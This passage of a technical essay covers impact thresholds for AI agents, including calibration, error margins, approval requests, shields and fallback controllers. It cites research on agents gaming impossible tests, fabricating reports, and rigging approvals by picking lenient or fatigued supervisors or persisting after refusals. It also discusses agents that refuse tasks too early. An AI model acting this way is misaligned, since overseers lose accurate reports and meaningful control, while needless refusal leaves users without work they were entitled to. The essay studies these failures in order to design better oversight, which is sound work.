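But the agent would use that permission more often than the people did. Suppose the people usually lost 0.02 and lost 0.08 only once, when someone dropped a plate. An agent that maximizes reward would accept a loss of 0.08 in every chore where this saved time. A designer could leave out the highest losses, but would then have to decide which were accidents and which, like breaking eggs, were part of the job. The state of a house also provides some evidence of what people avoid damaging. If a vase is still standing beside a busy path, people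 have probably been walking around it. Krakovna has pointed to a method that learns from such clues without asking anyone, but it produces a measure of what people care about, not a limit.

The designer can ask people whether they would accept concrete side effects, such as a scratched table or a broken window. Asking about the threshold directly is hard, because people don't know whether they would accept an average reduction in reachability of 0.1. The designer can then compute the option loss of each case and place the threshold between the highest loss people accept and the lowest loss they reject. If people accept a case with a loss of 0.3 but reject one with a loss of 0.1, the measure ranks the two cases in the wrong order. No threshold can then allow the first and rule out the second, so the designer should change the list of options or their weights.

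### Room for error

However the threshold is chosen, it has to be stricter than the limit people care about, because computed option losses contain errors. If that limit is $d$ and the true loss can exceed the computed loss by up to $e$, the verifier should require an upper bound of at most $d - e$ on the computed loss.

Overman and Bayati show that when a penalty compares an action's score with a baseline's, overseers' mistakes can affect both scores. If the total error in each score is at most $\sigma$, the penalty can be wrong by up to $2\sigma$. Suppose a harmful action gains at most 1 in utility and its correct penalty is at least 0.5. If the overseers make no errors, a penalty weight of 2 is enough. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight has to be $1/(0.5 - 0.2) \approx 3.3$, and with $\sigma = 0.2$ it has to be 10. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the proof no longer guarantees that any weight is safe.

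Because option loss is also a difference from a baseline, an error of up to 0.02 in each reachability in the five-state house could make the option loss wrong by up to 0.04. To keep the true loss within 0.1, the robot would need a computed loss of at most 0.06, and the harmless detour would pass at 0.056. With errors of up to 0.03 in each reachability, the maximum computed loss would fall to 0.04 and the detour would fail.

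Some designs divide the allowance into parts. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), language models discuss a question and then either act on an answer or defer. The standard setting has a total error budget of 0.15. It reserves 0.03 for statistical uncertainty and 0.02 for gaps in how the system represents the question, and the remaining 0.10 determines when the system may act. The system acted less often when the reserve for these gaps was larger. It also acted less often when the reserve for statistical uncertainty was smaller, because a smaller reserve requires stronger statistical evidence. The system generally used well under its full budget.

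The reserves can also use up all of the allowed risk. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers an agent that takes $H$ steps and must keep its total risk below $\delta$, while an attacker can raise the chance of missing an unsafe action by some amount at each step. The filter has to aim for a per-step risk of $\delta/H$ minus that amount. With a total risk of 0.05 over 25 steps, the target starts at 0.002, and an attacker who can add 0.0015 reduces it to 0.0005. Over 50 steps, the target starts at 0.001, which is less than the attacker can add, so the filter blocks every action.

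There is little evidence on how large the margin should be. In one experiment, *CASEL* gave an agent a budget for expected harm and subtracted the estimated harm of each step. The guarantee required that no estimate was too low, but 54% of the estimates for steps taken without intervention were too low. The harm from those steps exceeded the smaller of two budgets by 10% and the larger by 2%, so a modest margin would have been enough. A modest margin would not be enough if the world model omitted something important. When the model of the house leaves out the vase, the computed loss for the corridor is 0.033 instead of 0.542, and any margin large enough to cover that error would also stop the robot from carrying the box.

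### Who may change the number

The agent should have no way to raise its threshold, directly or indirectly. TurnTrout penalizes increases in the impact unit for this reason. Overman and Bayati's adjustable weight has a different weakness, because it depends on reports of violations. If four out of five violations go unreported, the system can hold the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is 25%. The agent should therefore not control the reports, because anyone who controls them also controls the limit.

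People can also misuse an adjustable limit. A reader of Turner's 2018 post warned that raising the limit step by step invites greedy reasoning. Each increase makes the agent more useful, and the absence of a disaster so far makes the next increase look safe, although the earlier trials didn't test the plans that a higher limit would allow. Turner agreed, but saw no reliable automatic way to find the lowest limit that is workable and still safe without relying on human values. He still preferred an adjustable limit to a method without one, where nobody knows in advance how much impact the agent will accept.

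*G-CARB* requires the designer to fix the scoring method and the list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. Someone who tries several scoring methods and keeps the one that allows the highest threshold loses the statistical guarantee. Fixing both in advance would also help with option loss. The people who benefit from a more productive agent could propose a higher threshold, but someone else should approve it, based on new evidence about the plans it would permit. Lowering the threshold needs less scrutiny as long as the agent has a safe way to stop. A request from the agent to exceed the limit in a single case is different, because the threshold stays the same for every other plan.

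## When the task cannot be done within the threshold

Suppose the designer of the five-state house sets the threshold at 0.05, with $\gamma_r = 0.9$. The corridor has an option loss of 0.542 and the detour 0.056. Both exceed the threshold, so the robot has no permitted way to carry the box to the kitchen. It can still stop safely by staying in the hall, because doing nothing has an option loss of 0.

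### Why no useful plan passes

A task may require a loss that exceeds the threshold. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, however long it searches for a better plan. Only a person can decide whether the result is worth the loss, so the agent should ask for an exception, or stop if nobody is there to grant one. The threshold itself should stay the same, since the next task may not require that loss.

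The threshold may instead be too tight. At 0.05 the house robot is not allowed to take the detour, although it could undo every step and no owner would object. The owner could grant an exception for each trip, but would have to approve the same harmless trip every day. Raising the threshold is better, with the same evidence and outside approval as for any other increase.

It is also possible that a harmless plan exists but the verifier has not proved it harmless. At a threshold of 0.1 the detour should pass, but its upper bound is 0.218 until the verifier finds the route back to the hall. More computing time or a plan that is easier to check may resolve this. Sometimes the world model lacks a fact that a person can supply, such as whether the passage door locks behind the robot. The agent should not ask for permission when only the proof is missing, because the person would be accepting a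 loss that may not exist. After a few such requests, the person would start to treat them all as false alarms.

The verifier's bounds separate this last cause from the other two. With $L^-(x)$ again the proved lower bound for plan $x$, the task is provably impossible within the threshold when

$$\min_{x \text{ achieves the task}} L^-(x) > d.$$

If the bounds leave any useful plan undecided, the task may still be possible within the threshold. Even when every useful plan measures above $d$, the bounds can't show whether the task requires side effects that people would mind or the threshold is too tight. An agent that can't tell should ask for an exception, because an exception affects only one plan.

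### Stopping and reporting

The simplest response is to stop and tell a person that the agent cannot reach the goal safely. This is safe as long as doing nothing is harmless, but it leaves the task undone. For that reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues reject this response when side effects are unavoidable. They define side effects as unavoidable when every policy that completes the task has some chance of causing them, as when a rug covers the whole floor and every route dirties it.

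The objection is convincing for dirt on a rug but much weaker for severe damage. Stopping also lets the owner cover the rug, which can prevent a side effect that the robot could not avoid by changing its policy.

Agents sometimes refuse a task too early. *R-HTN* (2026) compared three kinds of agent in a simulation with moving danger zones. Agents that followed orders reached two to three goals per episode and broke the safety rule four to six times. Agents that gave up a goal whenever the next move would break the rule never broke it but reached fewer goals. Agents that looked for another plan also never broke the rule, and they reached the most goals. An agent that proposes one plan at a time should therefore keep searching after the first plan fails.

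Language models often fail to recognise that a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed essential tools from 1,036 tasks and told nine models to stop if they could not do the task. The share of cases in which a model wrongly carried on ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (a small Qwen model). With a pass-fail rule, the verifier can determine whether any plan passes, so the design does not have to rely on the model's judgement.

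Models also break the rules less often when they have a legitimate way to stop. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5 passed this way in 54% of one set of tasks and o3 in 49%. When the models could end the task by flagging it for a human, the rates fell to 9% and 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

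Newer models did better on seven tasks from the same benchmark. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about the contradiction without pressuring them. None of them edited the protected tests in 46 runs, but they did not always report the problem to a human. Fable reported it in all 13 runs with strict instructions, but in none of the seven runs where it was told to stop if it found a flawed test. Sol reported it in two of 16 runs. A designer who wants a report therefore has to ask for one explicitly.

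The agent's report may also be false. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) gives evidence that language-model agents sometimes make things up when they cannot satisfy all their constraints, a situation that can arise after a routine failure in a connected system. Generating the report from the verifier's results is safer than letting the agent explain itself.

### One question to find a better plan

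The agent can ask the user what it may change instead of stopping. In their 2018 paper, which uses a linear program to rule out forbidden states, Zhang and colleagues divide the features of a house into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own position. It must never change locked features, such as a priceless vase. It does not know whether the user minds changes to unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. This is safe, but it rules out plans the user would not have minded.

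In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a far corner. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through a closed door, and the faster ones also require the robot to move one of two boxes. A third box and another door are out of the way.

The robot computes its dominating policies to find out which features are worth asking about. A policy is dominating if it would be the best safe one under some possible set of answers. The robot first assumes that it is free to change every unknown feature, and finds the carpet route. It then treats the carpet as locked and finds a route through the door and past a box, and it continues until no new features turn up. Only the carpet, the door and the two boxes matter. These four features have 16 subsets, and a pruning rule lets the robot skip 11 of them.

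The 2018 paper mainly covers a robot that already has a safe plan, perhaps a slow one, and may interrupt its user once to ask about at most $k$ features. Let $u(q, c)$ be the value of the best safe plan after the robot asks about the features in $q$, if the features in $c$ are the ones that are really free. The maximum regret of a question is the most that the robot could lose by asking it instead of another:

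$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\bigl[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\bigr].$$

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose its safe plan is worth 2, the carpet route 9 and the door route 7, and it may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user minds about the carpet but not the door. The robot then gets 2 when it could have had 7, a regret of $7 - 2 = 5$. If it asks about the door, the worst case is the reverse, with a regret of $9 - 2 = 7$. So it asks about the carpet. The rule ignores probabilities, though. If the user almost certainly minds about the carpet, asking about the door would be better.

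Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took much less time as $k$, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. A greedy method that adds carpets to the question one by one did about as well for small $k$. The gap between the new method and the alternatives was largest when all ten carpets mattered and $k$ was four. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, even random questions worked well.

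### Asking until a safe plan turns up

If no useful plan is safe to begin with, the robot has nothing to improve. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) handle this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. They require the robot to reach its goal, so staying put does not count as a solution. The robot asks about one feature at a time and stops when it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user. It knows the probability that each feature is free and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

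Their main example has four unknown features, which one can picture as carpets. The upper route to the switch crosses carpets 1 and 2, the lower route crosses carpets 1 and 3, and carpet 4 is on neither. Carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5, and carpets 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. A simple heuristic picks the route that is most likely to be safe and asks first about the carpet on it that is most likely to be free, which is carpet 2 or 3. Say it starts with carpet 2. One answer never settles the matter, so it always needs a second question. It needs a third if carpet 2 is locked and carpet 3 is free, because it still has to ask about carpet 1. The expected number of questions is

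$$2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 2.24.$$

It is better to start with carpet 1. If that carpet is locked, both routes fail and the robot is finished after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about carpet 2, and about carpet 3 only if carpet 2 is locked:

$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.$$

Zhang and colleagues' general method for finding such questions uses irreducible infeasible sets, a tool from linear programming. An irreducible infeasible set is a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but removing any one makes the rest satisfiable. Here the constraints are bans on dirtying particular carpets. The ban on carpet 1 is such a set by itself, since it blocks both routes. The bans on carpets 2 and 3 form another, since they block both routes only together.

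A safe plan exists if every irreducible infeasible set contains at least one free carpet. No safe plan exists if every route contains at least one locked carpet. Each of these is a set-cover problem, in which one tries to cover a collection of sets with as few elements as possible. The robot does not know in advance which of the two it can complete, so the simpler of the paper's two methods scores each carpet by its expected progress on both:

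$$\text{score} = p_{\text{free}} \times \text{share of infeasible sets covered} + p_{\text{locked}} \times \text{share of routes covered}.$$

Carpet 1 is in one of the two infeasible sets and on both routes, so it scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. Carpets 2 and 3 score 0.5 each. The robot asks about carpet 1, which is the best choice.

This score can produce a poor order of questions when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If carpet 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the score still ranks carpet 1 first, which leads to 2.71 questions on average. But there is probably no safe plan, and the quickest way to prove that is to ask about carpets 2 and 3 first, which takes 2.09 questions on average. The paper's other method finds this order by estimating how many questions would remain after each possible answer.

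The paper also gives a shortcut for computing the infeasible sets, but it does not always work. The shortcut takes every set of features that shares exactly one feature with each dominating policy. Suppose one route dirties the carpet and moves the box, another moves the box and opens the door, and a third dirties the carpet and opens the door. No set shares exactly one feature with each route, although bans on any two of these features form an irreducible infeasible set. A program that used the shortcut would find nothing left to cover and report that a safe plan exists before the robot had asked any questions. The linear program would still stop the robot from acting unsafely, but the robot would have no plan. A program should instead look for the smallest groups of bans that block every route.

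In the experiments, the robot had to cross a 6-by-6 grid with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 trials for each number of carpets. Both methods asked close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the best question exactly took about 41 seconds per question, while both methods took far less. In a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the robot spent only five seconds searching for infeasible sets before each question. The method that estimates the remaining questions still came closest to a robot that knew all the answers and asked only what it needed to confirm.

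### From carpets to a numerical limit

A user can say whether the robot may dirty a carpet, but would find it harder to judge a numerical limit on option loss. How well the method transfers therefore depends on the form of the rule.

A rule that limits the loss of each option separately carries over directly. Each option has its own constraint, $\ell_i \le d$, and counts as locked until a person releases it. The agent can ask "May I use up the eggs?" just as it would ask about a carpet.

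A limit on the average is harder, because the options share one allowance. Suppose there are ten equally weighted options and the threshold is 0.12. Cooking the omelette destroys the whole egg (a loss of 1) and makes the pan and the table harder to use (a loss of 0.3 each). The average loss is 0.16, so the plan fails. If the owner agrees to lose the egg and the agent stops counting it, the average falls to 0.06 and the plan passes. But the agent could instead ask permission only for the losses to the pan and the table. The average would then be 0.10, and the agent could break the egg without having mentioned it. Permission should therefore apply to one plan, with all its losses listed, and should not free any allowance for other uses.

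The agent can also report how far someone would have to relax the threshold. Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, distinguish dropping a constraint from weakening it by degrees. Their algorithm starts with the user's constraints fully relaxed and tightens each one as long as a solution remains. In the five-state house, a planner could do this by repeatedly halving the range between 0.05 and 1. After ten rounds, it would find the lowest threshold that allows the task, 0.056, to within 0.001. An owner who hears that the limit is 0.006 too low has reason to suspect that the threshold is too tight, but should ask what would break if the task needs 0.542. If the verifier has only upper bounds, these figures may overstate the loss.

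Constraints other than the threshold may also be worth relaxing. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and the owner also wants the box in the kitchen within one move. Going through the corridor takes one move but breaks the vase, which exceeds the threshold. The detour stays within the threshold but takes two moves. The threshold and the deadline form an irreducible infeasible set, meaning that they can't both be met but relaxing either one solves the problem. If the agent only asks permission to exceed the threshold, the owner may agree to lose the vase without learning that one extra move would save it. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) notes that modern solvers find such sets efficiently, although this can take a lot of computation. For problems with numbers and durations, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) warns that the number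 of possible relaxations grows dramatically, and suggests relaxing only the constraints that the user added.

The 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues also covers features that need more than a yes-or-no answer. For example, a user may allow the robot to open a door as long as it closes the door before it finishes. In their experiments, the greedy method used both its questions to ask whether the robot could open the door and whether it had to close it again. The minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet. Knowing about the carpet mattered more because closing a door takes only one extra step.

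### Routine approval

These methods assume that the user considers each question and answers it correctly, but evidence from coding agents suggests that people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out single actions. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request in each session, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

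Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. But damage on real computers fits the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

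Past approvals are therefore poor evidence that a threshold is too tight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A system that raised its threshold after every hundred approvals would permanently allow larger side effects, even if people had approved only because they were tired.

It would help if the agent asked less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, while asking at a rate that falls towards zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in states that resemble ones it has already asked about, and asks in all others. But if the mentor approves everything, the agent would learn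 to cause the same damage without asking.

Asking about whole plans also helps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people look at plans more closely, though plans may just be more debatable. Plans also contain information that single actions lack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. This matters for option loss, which can add up over many steps that each look harmless.

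Automated review is the usual alternative. However, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between constant permission requests and letting a language model they can hardly control decide for them. With a pass-fail rule, the verifier can approve routine plans by a published standard and leave only the exceptions to people.

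### Requests designed to get a yes

An agent that gains from being granted an exception has a reason to influence the supervisor's answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child would get a reward of 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. The paper calls such a process riggable, because the child can change the expected result by choosing whom to ask. An agent that wants an exception could likewise choose the most lenient supervisor, or wait until late in a long session to ask.

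Checking the average result is not enough to rule out manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it earns one if its side loses. A win for each colour is still rewarded half the time, so the process is not riggable, but the agent now has the much easier task of losing. Similarly, an agent could shift approvals to the requests it cares about most without changing the overall approval rate.

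Armstrong and colleagues' stronger condition is that the process must be uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. A designer can come closer to this by fixing in advance who answers requests and having a separate program write each one from the verifier's results. The request should list the options that the plan would destroy and the alternatives to it, including doing nothing. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests could also show whether the user can recover from the consequences. In its experiment on permission rules, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described each action without recommending approval.

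An agent can get past a person's refusals by persistence as well as by persuasion. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The 2020 method partly prevents this, because a "no" locks the feature and rules out every other plan that would change it. But the robot still asks about other features until a plan is allowed, which makes mistaken answers more dangerous. Suppose five plans would each destroy a different thing that the owner values, and the owner mistakenly says yes to 10% of such requests. The chance that the owner approves at least one of them is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

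A designer can limit the damage from mistaken approvals by setting a second, higher limit that no approval can override. Claude Code has a comparable rule for some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party. Its automated check is designed never to approve these actions, so the user has to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command personally. In the five-state house, the robot could act alone up to an option loss of 0.1, ask for approval between 0.1 and 0.3, and refuse above 0.3. It would refuse to take the corridor even if a tired owner said yes.

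## When every action fails, including doing nothing

An agent that can't do its task within the threshold can usually stop, but sometimes stopping causes damage. A car at motorway speed crashes if its controller stops steering. A robot that has unscrewed a leaking pipe floods the kitchen if it abandons the repair. A vase on a conveyor belt falls and breaks unless someone lifts it off. In situations like these, every option may fail the threshold, including doing nothing.

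### How the baseline can hide the danger

If the baseline is doing nothing from now on, doing nothing always passes. It is compared with itself, so its option loss is zero however bad the outcome. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. At any point the car will crash if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Letting go of the wheel has an option loss of zero because it is the same as doing nothing.

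Whether stopping a half-finished repair counts as a loss depends on when the imagined inaction begins. The stepwise baseline assumes the robot stops now, so actually stopping now counts as no loss. If the baseline instead assumes the robot never touched the pipe, the kitchen stays dry in the baseline, and stopping halfway counts as a loss. But if the pipe had already burst when the robot arrived, both baselines include the flood, and neither gives the robot a reason to turn off the water.

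The starting state works better as a baseline here, because the kitchen was dry or the vase was whole at the start. But comparing against it also counts changes that the agent should leave alone, such as a customer eating sushi, and under a pass-fail rule each of these can become a false emergency. In the sushi experiment, the agent could never get back to the starting state, so under the simplest measure every action scored the maximum of 1. A constant penalty has no effect on the agent's choice, but a pass-fail threshold anywhere below 1 would rule out every action.

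Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default than inaction, such as following the road, but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. A car's designer knows the task and could choose "slow down and stop at the roadside." Like inaction, that default would have zero loss by definition, so the designer would have to check its safety some other way.

### Keeping a passing action available

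It is better to avoid such situations than to choose well in them. Suppose a robot controls a cart on a hill with a ditch at the bottom. The cart starts out parked, and option loss is relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$, measured against that starting state:

| State | Option loss | Next state if the robot does nothing | Next state if it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | Parked | Rolling slowly (it releases the brake) |
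| Rolling slowly | 0 | Fast, high on the hill | Parked (it brakes) |
| Fast, high on the hill | 0.4 | Fast, near the bottom | Fast, near the bottom (it brakes too late) |
| Fast, near the bottom | 0.6 | In the ditch | In the ditch |
| In the ditch | 0.8 | In the ditch | In the ditch |

With a threshold of 0.7, only the ditch fails the test. If the test checks only the next state, the slow cart can speed up, because the loss high on the hill is only 0.4. Two steps later, the cart is in the ditch whatever the robot does.

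To prevent this, an action should pass only if some passing action will still exist in every state it may lead to. That next action has to meet the same condition, and so on without end. The designer can compute the states from which the robot can keep the rule forever by starting with all states that pass and repeatedly deleting those with no safe way on:

$$W_0 = \{s : L(s) \le d\}, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Succ}(s,a) \subseteq W_k\},$$

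where $\mathrm{Succ}(s,a)$ is the set of states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. The first list $W_0$ leaves out the ditch. The first round of deletion removes the fast cart near the bottom, since both its actions lead to the ditch. The second removes the fast cart high on the hill. The third removes nothing, so the process ends with two safe states, parked and rolling slowly. While the cart is rolling slowly, the robot has to brake, and doing nothing is the action that fails.

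If the deletions remove the starting state, no policy can guarantee the rule from there, and the designer should change the task, the threshold or the equipment before starting the agent. This can happen easily because every possible successor state has to be safe. If the brakes might fail even once in a million tries, the slow cart has no safe action either, and the robot can only leave the cart parked.

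A stricter threshold can help. At 0.3, both fast states fail from the start because relative reachability already counts the lost ability to stop. But averaging over many options can dilute that loss, and a measure of immediate damage would miss it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* repeats the deletion for several levels of harm. In its water-request example, missing a request has a harm of 0.8 and giving someone poisoned water has a harm of 1. For each level $b$, the method finds the states from which the agent can keep every later harm at or below $b$. A state's guaranteed harm level is the lowest $b$ for which this is possible. The agent may take only actions that preserve this level, and it chooses among them by its own reward.

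Suppose someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent works on its own task, it harms nobody in that step, but in the last step it can only serve poisoned water or miss the request, so only replacing the water passes. The paper proves that if the agent's model lists the possible next states correctly, the guaranteed harm level never rises under this rule, whatever the agent's own reward. The rule would work the same way with levels of option loss instead of harm to people.

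### Shields and backup plans

Nobody can list every state of a real car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the safe set from a coarse model that keeps only the details relevant to safety. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks an action. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid breaking the rule whatever the environment does next. A filter they call a shield either gives the learning agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

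One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second may flow out, whether the valve is open or closed. Each time the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres and nobody uses any water, the tank can reach its limit after three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since three seconds without inflow could empty a tank that holds 3.

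Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The coarse model may include behavior that never occurs, but it must include everything that can happen. If the tank does something the model excludes, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield permits every action. The designer should therefore treat such an observation as an alarm and switch to a fallback. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a learned model for the shield.

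Predictive controllers avoid computing the whole safe set in advance, but they make a new plan after every step, and a plan that looks good at one step may leave no permitted plan at the next. Engineers call a controller recursively feasible if having a permitted plan at one step guarantees that it will have one at the next, as *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) explains.

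The usual way to guarantee this is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states in which a known simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. Suppose the current plan has ten steps. After the first step, the other nine still lead to the terminal set, and the simple controller can supply a tenth that stays there, so a ten-step plan is available again. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses this argument and adds a safety margin around the planned path, because disturbances can push the system off it.

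*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses the same idea to filter the actions of any learning agent. An action passes if the filter can find a backup plan that begins with it and ends in the terminal set. Otherwise the filter changes the action as little as necessary. The terminal set can be more general than the usual one, so the filter may find no full-length plan even though it had one a step earlier. It then follows the rest of the earlier plan, and after that the terminal controller. In the cart example, a backup plan has to end with the cart parked. From the slow state, braking passes, but doing nothing fails because no backup plan begins with it.

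The simple version of this filter assumes that the model is exact for some known set of states and actions, and keeps every backup plan within that set. The full version assumes that, with a chosen probability, the real path stays within a widening band around the predicted one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the two general ways to allow for errors in a learned model, which are to treat them as a disturbance of limited size or as a probability distribution. If the real errors exceed the limit or don't follow the distribution, the guarantee no longer holds.

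### The ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the behaviour of a novice helicopter pilot, who stays low enough that simply switching off the engine still gives a safe landing. They call a policy $\delta$-safe if an agent that is recalled at a random time $T$ can return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[P\bigl(\text{the agent reaches home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\bigr)\Bigr] \ge \delta,$$

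where $S_T$ is its state at the time of the recall and $\pi_r$ is a return policy. The expectation covers chance events and all the world models that the agent considers possible, each weighted by its probability.

The same return policy has to work across these models. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot can't tell them apart. A way home exists in either possible world, but any single policy gets the robot home only half the time, so the robot shouldn't enter the room if $\delta$ is 0.9. Planning with the average of the possible models would also be a mistake, because Moldovan and Abbeel show that a policy can be safe in the average model but unsafe given what the agent knows.

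This condition can't be written as a list of safe states. A small risk may be acceptable once but not repeatedly, so whether an action is safe depends on the rest of the policy. The deletion method avoids this problem by requiring certainty. Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently, but it also rules out some safe policies. Their method worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. It still depends on a sound belief about how the world works, and requiring the agent to return to one home state would rule out making the omelette.

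The agent may also not know at first which actions are safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a small set of actions known to be safe and extends it step by step, assuming that similar states are about equally safe. With high probability, its agent explores everything it can safely reach without getting stuck or breaking the rule.

### A fallback verified in advance

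All these methods can fail if the model is wrong, so the agent needs a fallback that relies on fewer assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one for a self-driving car. The main system has to meet a full specification of safe and useful driving, but only in the scenarios its world model covers. A backup system has a narrower specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. While the car drives, monitors check whether the main system's assumptions still hold and trigger the backup if they don't. There can be several levels of backup.

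For example, in a self-driving car, the main system's proof might assume a mapped road and clear weather. The backup might only have to stop the car without hitting anything, and its proof might assume only working brakes and a limit on how fast other vehicles move. The backup wouldn't take passengers to their destination, but a verifier could prove it safe in many more situations. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state first.

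Two redundant parts that each fail at most once in $n$ uses fail together at most once in $n^2$, provided the failures are independent. If a car's main system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, the car is left without protection once in a million. But if both use the same map, an error in the map may make them fail together, and the risk could be close to one in 1,000. A backup that doesn't need the map is therefore worth much more than a second copy of the main system.

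The fallback also has to start in time. Braking works as a fallback for the cart only from the slow state. If a monitor takes one step to detect a problem and the robot does nothing in the meantime, the cart will then be moving too fast to stop. The designer has to include this delay when computing the safe set, and the main system may enter only states from which the fallback will still work after the delay.

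### The least bad action

Prevention and fallbacks can both fail. A flood may start in a way that nobody modelled, or a tree may fall onto the road in front of the car. If every action then exceeds the threshold, the agent can choose the one that exceeds it by the least. For option loss, the excess is $\max(0, L(x) - d)$, as in an exact penalty. The baseline must not be doing nothing from now on, because doing nothing would then have no excess and the agent would always choose it.

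Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, apply this approach to self-driving cars. In their system no outcome is infeasible, because the car has to choose the least terrible outcome even when all of them are terrible. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. If a speed rule scores only 0 or 1, a car that has to break the limit gets the same score however long it speeds, so they suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

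A rulebook ranks rules by priority. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, a car will cross a double line to get around an obstacle. When all the rules form a single ranked list, they have the same strict order used in earlier work on minimum-violation planning, which looks for the path that breaks the rules least. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked, so that developers can settle those cases differently.

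A simpler method is to drop whole rules in a fixed order until some action passes. Suppose a robot has to finish by noon, stay out of the bedroom and keep its option loss below 0.1, and the tap that would stop a flood is in the bedroom. Dropping the deadline doesn't help, so the robot also drops the ban on entering the bedroom and can then reach the tap, with the limit on option loss still in force. But unlike measuring each violation, this method leaves a dropped rule with no effect, so the robot might knock over everything in the bedroom if that were quicker and the damage stayed within the limit.

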